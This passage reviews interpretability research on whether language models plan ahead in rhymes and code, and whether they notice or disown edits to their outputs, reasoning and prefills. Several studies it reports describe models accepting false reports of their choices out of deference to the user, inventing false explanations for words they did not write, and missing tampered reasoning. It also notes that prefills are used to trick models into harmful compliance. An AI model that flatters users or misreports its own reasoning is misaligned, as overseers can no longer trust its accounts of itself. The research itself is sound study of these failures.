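Hanna and Ameisen found similar features when the model had to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left". These sentences are stronger evidence of planning than "an accountant", which a model may treat as a single expression and so write without planning. It is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1" as a unit. Some of the smaller models could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they had computed the later word without using it to choose the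 earlier one.

The same models showed little backward planning in couplets. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while they normally rhymed about 60% of the time. To test whether a model had worded the second line to lead to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the line's last word and had the model finish the line again, still steering it towards that rhyme. They did the same with the second line the model had written before any steering. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the new wording had not made that rhyme more likely.

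The features suggest that these models mostly improvise. As the second line nears its end, the model attends back to the end of the first line and picks up the sound to rhyme with. The larger models showed a few exceptions. For example, a feature for "night" helped produce the whole phrase "in the night".

### Where open models get their rhymes

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could often predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average. In ordinary text, similar probes did no better at that distance than always guessing common words.

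They then tested whether the models used this information. In one test, the first line ended in "fright", and they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a line that ended in "fear". They made similar replacements at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer. Each entry is based on 100 completions.

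| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, a few attention heads (the components that carry information between positions) copy the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break about halfway through the network, and the model then uses that copy. The other models also represent the rhyme at the line break, but changing it there has almost no effect on their output because they still take the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

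The high figures for the last word are weak evidence of planning. Replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is much like changing the word in the text. A model that improvised would also change its rhyme, since it would attend to that word when it needed a rhyme. The result at the line break in Gemma-3-27B is more interesting, but Ma and Rui measured only which rhyme the model used, not which word. Gemma may carry forward only a sound and choose a word to fit it later.

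Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, seem to contradict this. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe implicit planning as universal among them. But their steering results are similar to Ma and Rui's. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, whereas steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues count steering at the last word as evidence of forward planning, although a model that improvised could respond the same way.

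Their evidence for backward planning is stronger. They removed the last word from second lines that the models had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and had the model finish them without seeing the first line. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. Since the first line was gone, the remaining words must have led towards the rhyme. Lines that a model had written while steered towards a new rhyme led towards that rhyme about as well. For example, steering Gemma2 9B towards "-ain" made it favour "enduring sun and rain" over "enduring every trick".

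The change in that example comes only in the last three words. The two attention heads that accounted for most of the effect in Gemma2 9B also usually mattered towards the end of the line. So the models may have prepared for the rhyme only a few words in advance. Steering may also have changed the line's subject as well as its rhyme, since lines that end in "night" and "light" tend to have similar subjects.

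This may explain why Hanna and Ameisen found so little backward planning in couplets. They kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the line, so the wording had less to add. Maar and colleagues removed every other clue and tested whether the wording alone did better than chance. Wording that only slightly favoured the rhyme could therefore pass their test but fail Hanna and Ameisen's.

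Small models seem not to plan at the line break. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme produced the new rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Adding a feature for a particular word at the line break had a strong effect, but only on the next word. The chosen word began the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), had presented results from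 similar models as a replication of Anthropic's result. A correction in July 2026 narrowed this claim because the position that mattered was just before the rhyming word, where a model that improvised would also choose its rhyme.

### Plans in code and stories

Nainani and colleagues also looked for planning in code, which is what an agent that fixes tests writes. They examined Gemma-2-2B on 60 short programming problems that it could solve. They counted the model as planning only if it had a feature that pointed to a later token, and if suppressing that feature changed the next token, altered something in between and removed the later token. By this standard, the model planned in 13 problems and improvised in 11. They could not classify the rest.

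In one problem, the model had to write a program that sorted pairs of items by the second item in each pair. It named the list and then wrote a comma, which makes sense only if a further instruction follows. Eight tokens later it wrote the "1" that tells the program to use the second item, counting from zero. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The model seems to have written the comma in order to write the "1" later. The evidence is imperfect because the researchers accepted a feature if the later token was among the ten it promoted most, and the other nine were sometimes unrelated to the task.

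Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. Four newer models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories. Another model then divided the stories into events and recorded whether each event changed a character's mind, a relationship or the world of the story. Probes used the activations at the end of one event to predict what kinds of event would follow, and they did better than guesses based on overall frequencies for at least four events ahead. But they did better than a program given only the story so far only when predicting the next event. The longer-range predictions may therefore reflect what a reader could guess from the text.

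Jung and colleagues also tried to change how many of a story's events concerned relationships by steering the model. This worked in OLMo but failed in Gemma. They steered OLMo at every token, so the result doesn't show that a state at one point in a story determines an event much later.

### How far ahead, and in which models

The causal evidence extends only two tokens ahead for "accountant", eight for the sorting program, and about one line of verse for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B. In each case, something such as a definition, a rhyme or a program's requirements narrows down the later word well in advance. None of these experiments shows a model planning a whole paragraph in its activations.

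Planning increased with size among the Qwen-3 models, but size doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Gemma2 9B used the line break, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did not. Ma and Rui leave open whether the architecture or the training is responsible.

Training could strongly affect how much a model plans. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally scored higher on planning than versions without this training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text does little to encourage planning backwards. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from the words it wrote itself, so a bad choice can spoil the rest of its answer.

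This is a reason to expect more planning in the largest models of 2026, which none of these experiments examined. However, a model that writes out its reasoning can also write out its plan, and may then rely less on one held in its activations. Only interventions on the models themselves could settle this, and for closed models they require the developer's cooperation.

### Representing a word and knowing one will write it

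At the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit", but it wrote only "rabbit", so the presence of "habit" in its activations did not mean that it would write that word. *Before the Choice* describes a study by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues in which models' internal states contained information about correct continuations that the models did not use. So a model can represent a word it might write without representing that it *will* write it.

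An active feature for a word doesn't by itself show that the model plans to write that word. Anthropic's "green" feature responds to the word "green" in many kinds of text, and Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features also seem simply to represent a word. A model reading an article about rabbits presumably has active "rabbit" features too, even if it will never write the word. The "rabbit" features at the line break are part of a plan because they affect what the model writes in the next line.

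The researchers also didn't ask the models what they were about to write. A state can guide a model's output without informing the model's description of that output, as another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues illustrates. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, it estimated the sum and separately worked out the last digit, then combined the two. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

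Researchers could test this directly by stopping Claude at the line break of a couplet and asking how the next line will end. The question wouldn't change the activations at the line break, because later text can't affect earlier positions. Researchers could then suppress "rabbit" in those activations and see whether both the answer and the line changed. If only the line changed, the activations would be guiding Claude's writing but not its report. If both changed to "habit", the same activations would be guiding both, though this might not amount to knowledge.

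## Whether models notice when their output has been altered

Researchers can change the text a model has written, instead of its activations, and see how it responds. By the replay argument, once the software has processed the edited text, nothing in the model's state can show that it was edited. But the model may still notice that a word is odd, that two passages conflict, or that the style isn't its own, as any careful reader might.

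### Telling a model that it made the other choice

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment with swapped photographs to test whether people notice when these judgements are reversed. Fifty online workers each compared twenty pairs of AI answers. After four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain their choice. The workers objected in only 18 of 200 cases (9%).

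One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" by the brightness of the planet Venus. The page showed the other answer, which said Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Few of the explanations were as clear as this. Wu used language models to sort them by content and checked the results. Only 21% drew on the answer on the page, while 34.5% drew on the answer the person had originally chosen and 35.5% were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Wu treats the explanations that fit the original choice as a sign of implicit memory. But those participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet, like many of the people whose pupils Grassi and colleagues measured, or they may have had a reason ready and hardly read the page. Nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire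 afterwards, so the 9% figure doesn't show that the other 91% of swaps went unnoticed.

In the second part of the study, fifteen models compared 200 pairs of answers and gave reasons for their choices. The next message misreported the choice. If a model had chosen B, for instance, the message said "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. Nine models accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33%.

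Most of the models seem to have done far better than people, but they had an easier task. Each model's first reply was still in its context window, so it could check a false statement against that reply. The people saw a false record and could check it only against their memories.

Wu then repeated the test with a first reply that contained only the letter of the chosen answer. Four models accepted the false report significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. This suggests that DeepSeek-R1 had been detecting the error by comparing the message with the reasons in its earlier reply. If it had tracked its preference some other way, removing the reasons should have had less effect. But models may also make less settled choices when they give only a letter. Wu found that models accepted the false report more readily when their original choice had differed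 from the human annotators', which may mean that those choices were close.

Six models still objected nearly every time without their written reasons, and one model objected more often than before, so it is wrong to say that models in general depend on matching their earlier reasoning. But these results don't show that the six models knew their choices without a record, because the letter was still in the context. So were the two answers, and Wu suggests that these models went back to them. A model that compares the same answers again will usually reach the same verdict, especially when the software always picks the most likely token, as it did here.

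A stricter test would replace the letter with the other one. According to the replay argument, a model could then object only because the original answer now seemed better, not because it remembered choosing it.

A model can also notice the false report and accept it anyway. In a trial run, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer "unhelpful and repetitive", but after the false report it praised the same answer as focused and clear, even though its criticism was still in its context. It may have gone along with the user, as models often do. When a message described the choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better, thirteen models gave way in a median of 91.4% of cases.

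### Replacing a word as the model writes

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered models' output while they were still writing. Nineteen open models answered 100 simple questions, such as how many days there are in a week. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli repeated this with 100 different words, and with the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share.

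Cetoli measured how predictable the later text was by its surprisal, *s* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token it then produced. Surprisal is near 0 for a token that is almost certain and 0.69 for one with a probability of 50%. In all nineteen models, the eight tokens after a replacement had a higher average surprisal than the model's unaltered answer to the same question. The increase ranged from 0.06 to 0.54. At 0.54, the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities was about 42% lower.

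Three of the nineteen models also judged the replies. Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, though 12–48% still gave the right answer. Models differed most in how often they remarked that a word was out of place, from 1% to 46%. The judges found that fewer than one reply in a thousand said that a word had been substituted. Even "Mandela effect" disrupted the replies more than it prompted comments on them.

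When models did comment, they usually gave an innocent explanation. Qwen2.5-72B wrote "Rowboat" after giving the number of days in a week, then said it had meant to write "That's all!" and apologised for its mistake. Qwen2.5-14B attributed a stray "doormat" to a typing error in the user's question. Gemma 3 27B explained its "scarf" as an attempt to be playful.

When a model calls the replaced word a slip, its explanation is wrong but plausible. In ordinary use, the sampling software occasionally picks a very unlikely word, and the network receives that word exactly as it received Cetoli's replacements. "I was trying to be playful" is a worse explanation because it supplies a purpose for a word that the model didn't produce for any purpose.

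Cetoli says that every model registered the replacement internally. The rise in surprisal shows that the replacement affected every model, but text is harder to predict after a stray word no matter who put it there. The same network would show the same rise if a developer had typed the whole corrupted answer into its turn. The models with the largest rise also did not comment most often. The rise was largest in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on the odd word in 13% of replies. Qwen2.5-14B had a third of that rise and remarked on the word in 46% of replies.

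The near absence of replies that mention a substitution is also hard to interpret. The software replaced "the" in everything the model wrote, including its comments on the problem, so no model could write that the missing word was "the". One reply came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern". But a model could still have written that somebody was changing its words, and in the examples Cetoli gives, none did. The judges may also have been too generous. They gave credit to Qwen2.5-72B after it listed "Hammock" before Monday, called it a typo and wrote that it "should be replaced with Sunday". That reply proposes a correction rather than reporting a substitution.

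All nineteen models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and some were compressed to fit. Cetoli replaced only one word, though a very common one. The judges were themselves imperfect language models. The results may not hold for larger models, which might be harder to derail and so have more opportunity to identify what went wrong.

### Edited reasoning and inserted answers

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of their samples of reasoning, put the samples into the turns of four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and warned the models that someone might have changed the reasoning. In one version of the test, they deleted the second half of the reasoning, and in another they replaced all of it with a different model's reasoning on the same problem. The models were only modestly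 better than chance at detecting the changes, and often not significantly better. Without a warning, they didn't comment on either change.

A deletion leaves nothing for the model to find, except perhaps a gap. Kimi K2.5 once spotted a gap because the reasoning went through the possible answers in order and skipped from G to I. An insertion is easier to find. When Napa and colleagues inserted a sentence about the Amazon rainforest and told the models that they had added a sentence, the models picked it out between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. They hardly ever located a deleted or reworded step. In another test, the researchers inserted a sentence that concerned the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning, and the models did worse than chance at telling whether anyone had changed the text.

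The models were also about as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning as changes to their own. We would expect this if they detect edits by reading, since a sentence about the rainforest is out of place in reasoning about chemistry, whichever model wrote it. An earlier informal study by Cywiński and colleagues, from November 2025, is consistent with this. According to Napa and colleagues, it found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely remarked on edits to their reasoning, but did so more often when an edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

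An unnoticed edit can change what a model does next. *Process or Result?* (2025) reports that altered tokens at the end of a model's reasoning can lead it to ignore the correct steps before them. If someone edited the last line of the file-renaming agent's plan, the agent might follow that line even though everything above it pointed to a different file.

Larger models do better in some conditions. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, collected everyday questions on which a model always gave the same preference, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters. They put text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's own turn and asked whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on whether they were in its reasoning, its answer or an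 earlier turn, and never disowned unaltered text. With the most helpful instructions, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, although warnings generally also led models to disown more of their own text.

Claude made no false accusations in the main test, which is impressive, but it seems to have recognised the insertions largely by their style. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had reworded it, and less often when it imitated their own answers. In another experiment, a software fault had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2, and Claude cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own.

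When the false text was in an earlier turn, Claude returned to its usual preference without recognising the insertion in 28% of trials. Claude may simply have answered the question again because it was still in the context, which is a simpler explanation than that it knew at some level that the text was foreign. Across the models, how often they returned to their usual preference had almost no correlation with how well they detected insertions (*r* = 0.08).

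When models weren't asked about authorship, they almost never objected to replaced turns, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes did. In one conversation, the inserted turn had Claude boasting of fraud, and Claude replied that the statements were "not things I would actually say". This is a sound inference from what Claude would say, but it doesn't draw on any memory of the original turn.

### Recognising self-written text

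A model can use style to identify its own writing only if it knows what its writing is like. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, gave a small chat model pairs of summaries or continuations of a text and asked which one it had written. It could tell its own texts from people's and, in most tests, from other models'. But its texts tended to be longer, and it was using length as a clue. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from people's but mostly not from other models'.

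The model was less accurate when shown one text at a time. It was more likely to claim its own text than the human one in 52–66% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The base model, which hadn't had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, did no better than guessing on texts it had written. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned what its writing is like from experience of its own output during that later training.

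A model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to a human's. In most of the tests, Llama would have done better by relying on this difference alone, but its answers had almost no correlation with how probable it found the text. The agent in the three-token example could have judged authorship by the probabilities it had computed for each word, but Llama didn't seem to use such probabilities.

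*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) likewise found that a simple classifier could use models' activations to distinguish their own news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. But a model may not be able to report the information that a classifier can read from its activations. And because people wrote all the other summaries, the classifier may have been detecting machine writing in general rather than that model's own.

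When models say who wrote a text, its quality often influences their answer. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models and found that the models strongly tended to claim whichever text they thought was better. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a coding session if it had succeeded. By contrast, most of the models tested in *Know Thyself?* (2025) hardly ever said that a text was theirs, and none did much better than chance at naming which of ten models had written it.

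St. Amand and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on the task, whether the model saw one text or two, and whether the text was in the user's turn or the model's. Training a model on one version of the test could improve its performance on other versions. But even a perfectly trained model couldn't distinguish a text it had written from an identical text typed by someone else.

### People and models compared

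Both people and models respond to changes they don't report. People's pupils widened at swaps they didn't report, and a third of the explanations in Wu's study fitted the choice the page had hidden. In Cetoli's models, surprisal rose whether or not they commented on the change. However, a participant's pupils presumably widened because the photograph wasn't the one they had chosen, and a bystander would have had no reason to be surprised. Surprisal would rise just as much in a copy of the model that had written none of the text. A true counterpart to the pupil response would depend on the model having written the text. If the replay argument is right, no experiment that changes only the text can find one.

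The explanations that participants and Gemma invented are more alike. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had, and Gemma claimed to have been playful. When Cetoli's software had inserted "canoe" into an answer about Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Wait, I mean Canberra", much like the people who heard themselves say "grey" and added "no, green". Gemma could have made this correction without remembering what it had intended to say, since the question was still in its context and the answer was easy to work out again.

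But the people in headsets had really said "green", whereas it is less clear that the model had said "the". The network had made "the" the most likely next word and the software had picked it, but the network received only the replacement. If the agent includes the software, somebody changed what it said, but if the agent is the network alone, it is more accurate to say that somebody intercepted a word on its way out and sent back another.

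Typists and models both trusted the visible record. The typists accepted blame for errors on the screen, and DeepSeek-R1 relied on its written reasons. But the typists' finger movements still reflected what they had actually typed, whereas a model has no separate record of its original output once its whole context has been edited and reprocessed.

When someone replaces a single word, though, the states computed just before it remain, and they still favour the word the model was about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes that models can check a text against such earlier states when they decide whether they meant to produce it. To test this, researchers have to leave the replacement word in place and change the states before it.

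## Whether models consult an earlier intention when claiming an output as theirs

Researchers can alter a model's activations directly to compare two runs that contain the same conversation, including the same inserted word, and differ only in what the network computed before that word. By the replay argument, editing the text could not produce such a pair. If the model says it meant the word in one run but not in the other, its answer must depend on those earlier computations.

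### A prefilled word and an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment of this kind on nine Claude models. The clearest results came from Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the most capable of the nine, though newer models have since overtaken them. Lindsey used concept injection, which adds a pattern associated with a known concept to a model's activations. To find the pattern for "bread", he prompted the model with "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted its average activations for other words.

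Lindsey gives Claude a sentence and asks for the word that comes to mind on reading it, but fills in Claude's answer with a random word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asks whether Claude meant to say that word, Claude usually says it was an accident. Lindsey repeats the conversation, this time adding the activation pattern for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence, before the inserted answer. Claude now says more often that it meant to say "bread", and makes up a reason why the word came to mind. One reason is so strange that Claude backs away from it in the same reply, while another is plausible enough for Claude to assert it confidently.

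Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply called the word an accident. Replies that claimed the word and then backed down did not count as calling it an accident, so the results include some hesitant claims. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often with the matching pattern than with no injection or with the pattern for some other word, so a general disturbance of the activations doesn't explain the effect. Injecting the matching pattern after the inserted word, at the question about whether Claude had meant it, had no similar effect. This counts against the idea that the injection just made Claude inclined to talk about bread.

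The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the network's layers. In Lindsey's other experiments on Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through, but injecting there had no effect on whether Claude claimed the word. He concludes that Claude uses different mechanisms for different questions about its internal states rather than one general ability to inspect them.

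Many of the other models showed a smaller effect. But for each model, Lindsey reports the largest reduction across all layers and injection strengths, and the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be above zero even if there is no real effect.

To judge whether it meant to say a word, a model has to estimate how likely it was to say that word. It could recompute this from the text, or it could use the prediction it made at the time, which is still in its cached states. Lindsey infers that Opus 4.1 relies at least partly on the stored prediction. He suggests that certain attention heads compare the word in the transcript with the prediction stored at earlier positions. Developers have a reason to train models to make this judgment well, since people use prefills (text inserted into the model's response) to trick models into complying with harmful requests.

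### A changed intention or a changed sentence

Lindsey injected the concept at the sentence Claude was reading, not at the point where Claude would have chosen its answer, so he may have changed what Claude took the sentence to be about. Suppose the sentence says that a train arrived late. If the states at those tokens now represent bread as well as trains, "bread" becomes a reasonable word to come to mind. A model that had stored no intention, and worked out again what it would have said, would then also accept the word.

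Lindsey checked that Claude could still copy the sentence accurately during the injection, so Claude had not misread the words. But a person can copy a sentence perfectly and still be reminded of bread. A related experiment has the same limitation. Lindsey injected a concept while Claude read a sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Opus 4.1 could often do both, so the concept had not overwritten the text, but it could still have affected how Claude understood it.

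The other controls don't help with this problem. Injecting the wrong concept should have little effect under either reading, because a sentence that seems to be about volcanoes gives Claude no reason to say "bread". Injecting the right concept after the answer should also have little effect, because it leaves the sentence as it was.

Lindsey recorded the pattern when the model was about to talk about bread, which gives some support to the interpretation that it represents an intention. But the model had also just read the word "bread" in the prompt, so the pattern probably represents both the intention and the word.

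A better test would leave the states at the sentence unchanged and add the pattern only at the last position before the answer, where the network computes the answer's first word. Later positions would still have access to the original states, and only the prediction would be different. If Claude still claimed the word, it would be much harder to argue that it had misunderstood the sentence.

### Greater confidence on a model's own text

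Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that models respond differently to their own writing even when nobody asks who wrote it. They measured entropy, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

Entropy is the average surprisal of the next token under the model's own probabilities. It is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.

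Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. The gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 in models with about 70 billion parameters, and close to zero in models with about 2 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had no such gap.

G. and Lindsey describe this as models recognising their own text. But by the replay argument, a copy that had never produced any of the text would have had the same entropy. So the models recognised text of the kind they would write, if "recognised" is the right word.

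Part of the explanation seems to be that an unexpected token makes a model less sure of what comes next. To test this, G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text, ranging from very likely to unlikely, and measured how the entropy changed. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

*S* is the surprisal of the added token, and *a* measures how strongly the model responds when a token is more surprising than expected. *a* was similar for chat and web text, and for the base model. The constant *β* was close to zero except in chat, where it was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as it should have expected. Adding activation patterns associated with high surprise raised entropy, and adding patterns associated with low surprise reduced it. This could also explain the rise in surprisal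 after Cetoli's software replaced "the" with "scarf".

Chat models also seem to settle on a topic early. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting, and collected 50 answers to each. The chat model repeated the same topic much more consistently than the base model did. G. and Lindsey take this to mean that the chat model commits to a topic before its first token. However, a model that strongly favours one food will name it nearly every time, even if it chooses only when it reaches the word.

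They then started the answer with words about a particular topic, such as "Haggis is". In all eight cases, the chat model had higher entropy in the rest of its answer when the user had made an open request, such as for any food, than when the user had asked about that topic. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the opening words narrowed down an open question. The chat model's higher entropy could mean that it had planned to write about something else, or that it had firm expectations about how an answer to an open request should begin, without having chosen a topic.

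### Swapping the states behind a question

For a more direct test, G. and Lindsey told the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer (a prefill). Llama had to answer a question, examine its answer, and then say whether the answer contained a prefill. G. and Lindsey then replaced the cached keys and values at the user's question with those from a related question. They could do this after the answer was complete, just before Llama began to examine it, so the words of the answer and the states computed while writing it stayed the same.

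In one version, Llama freely chose a food to write about and correctly said that nobody had prefilled its answer. When the researchers replaced the states for the open request with those for the request about haggis, Llama wrongly reported a prefill. They could produce this false report in all eight topics, although in three of them swapping the states at the first token did not work.

In the other version, they prefilled an answer to the open request with text about haggis. Llama correctly reported the prefill, but no longer did so after they swapped in the states for the request about haggis. They tested this on the five topics where Llama reliably detected short prefills. Before the swap, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards it was below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

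G. and Lindsey conclude that Llama stores what it intends to say at the tokens of the user's question, and compares this with its answer when it has to give a verdict. The rival reading is even harder to exclude here than in Lindsey's earlier experiment, because the states for "Describe haggis" represent the question as well as anything Llama planned to say. After the swap, Llama is in effect examining an answer to a question about haggis, so an answer about pizza looks out of place while one about haggis looks normal. Anyone who read the question and the answer could reach the same verdict without knowing what Llama had intended.

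The study has no counterpart to Lindsey's copying test. Asking Llama after the swap what the user had asked would help. If it answered with the question about haggis, the swap would have changed its representation of the request as well as any plan. Researchers can't avoid this by choosing a better pair of questions, because the same question always produces the same states. They would have to find and change only the part of those states that represents the chosen topic.

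The swap does show that Llama isn't judging by style alone, since its verdicts reverse without any change to the wording of the answer. In a run without any swap, Llama explained a verdict of "prefilled" by saying that a phrase about a summer sky was more elaborate than its usual language. Such remarks about style may therefore leave out much of what determines its verdict.

The verdict also seems not to depend on the surprise that affects entropy. G. and Lindsey divided the effect of the swap into the part that lay along the patterns they had found for surprise and entropy, and the rest. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest had the full effect. So a model can use one mechanism to become less certain after text it wouldn't have written, and another to report that someone else wrote it. This may explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found that a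 smaller Llama's judgements of authorship had almost nothing to do with how probable it found the text.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey sets four conditions for a model to count as aware of an internal state. The model's description of the state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning it would change if the state were different. The state must influence the description internally, so the model can't have inferred the state from its own output. Lastly, the model must represent that it is in the state before reporting it, which he calls metacognitive representation.

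The last condition, metacognitive representation, excludes a case in which researchers inject the concept of love and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The sentence is true, but the injection may only have made the model more likely to say the word. Lindsey accepts that his experiments don't show metacognitive representation directly. He looks for indirect evidence by asking questions whose answers are not the injected concept, such as whether the model notices an unusual thought.

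Lindsey told Claude that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it reported none in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted only replies that reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so Claude could not have inferred the injection from seeing itself write about the concept.

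Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection 54% of the time and Llama 32%, and neither reported one when nothing had been injected. Both were much worse at naming the concept. When Qwen named the wrong one, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and its wrong guesses weren't clearly related to the injected concept. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, the model reported injections about as often but named the concept less often, especially if the injection had been in the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that when they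 do name the concept, it is because the injection is still making them more likely to mention it.

Even detection of an injected thought is easy to confuse with a tendency to agree. At some settings, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than this, but at many layers it was just as likely to report an injection in a different model, about which it had no evidence. At other layers it did distinguish itself from the other model, and Lederman and Mahowald at first treated this as evidence of direct access to its own states. They became less confident when they found that a longer prompt about Qwen itself reduced its reports much as asking about the other model did.

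Singh and colleagues argue that even direct access to internal states would not be enough for introspection. Every computation in a network uses internal states, yet a program that judges whether a film review is positive isn't introspecting. They say introspection also requires a second-order state, one that represents something about another state. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large would often be right without needing to represent them as its own. In their experiments, models often mistook unusual prompts for injections, which suggests that the models may be using something like this rule. When the researchers added "someone manipulated the text" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell unusual prompts from injections.

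They also found a simpler explanation for some experiments without injection, in which a model sees examples labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. A small classifier given only the input words did as well as the model, so the model did not need access to its activations to do the task. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell close to that of always giving the most common label.

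### What happens inside a model that reports an injection

Three other studies from 2026 examined how models detect injections. In one, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found features in Gemma 3 27B that make "No" its default answer. An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, which suppress the "No" features. When the researchers restored the leading "No" features to their usual level, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept depended on largely separate mechanisms, in agreement with Lederman and Mahowald.

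A general push towards "yes" doesn't fully explain these reports. The model sometimes reported an injection both when the researchers added a pattern and when they added its exact opposite, so the answer can't depend on a single direction in the activations. Detection also depended on training. The base model claimed to detect injections about as often without one as with one, and OLMo 3.1 32B models first learned to tell the difference when developers trained them to prefer some answers over others. Gemma had been detecting more injections than it reported, since removing a pattern associated with refusing requests raised measured detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%.

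In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models a list of ten words and injected a concept at one of them. The model had to give the position of that word, or answer "none". The researchers scored only its first token, so it had no output of its own to read. On average the models found the right position between 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, although the researchers had selected concepts that worked well.

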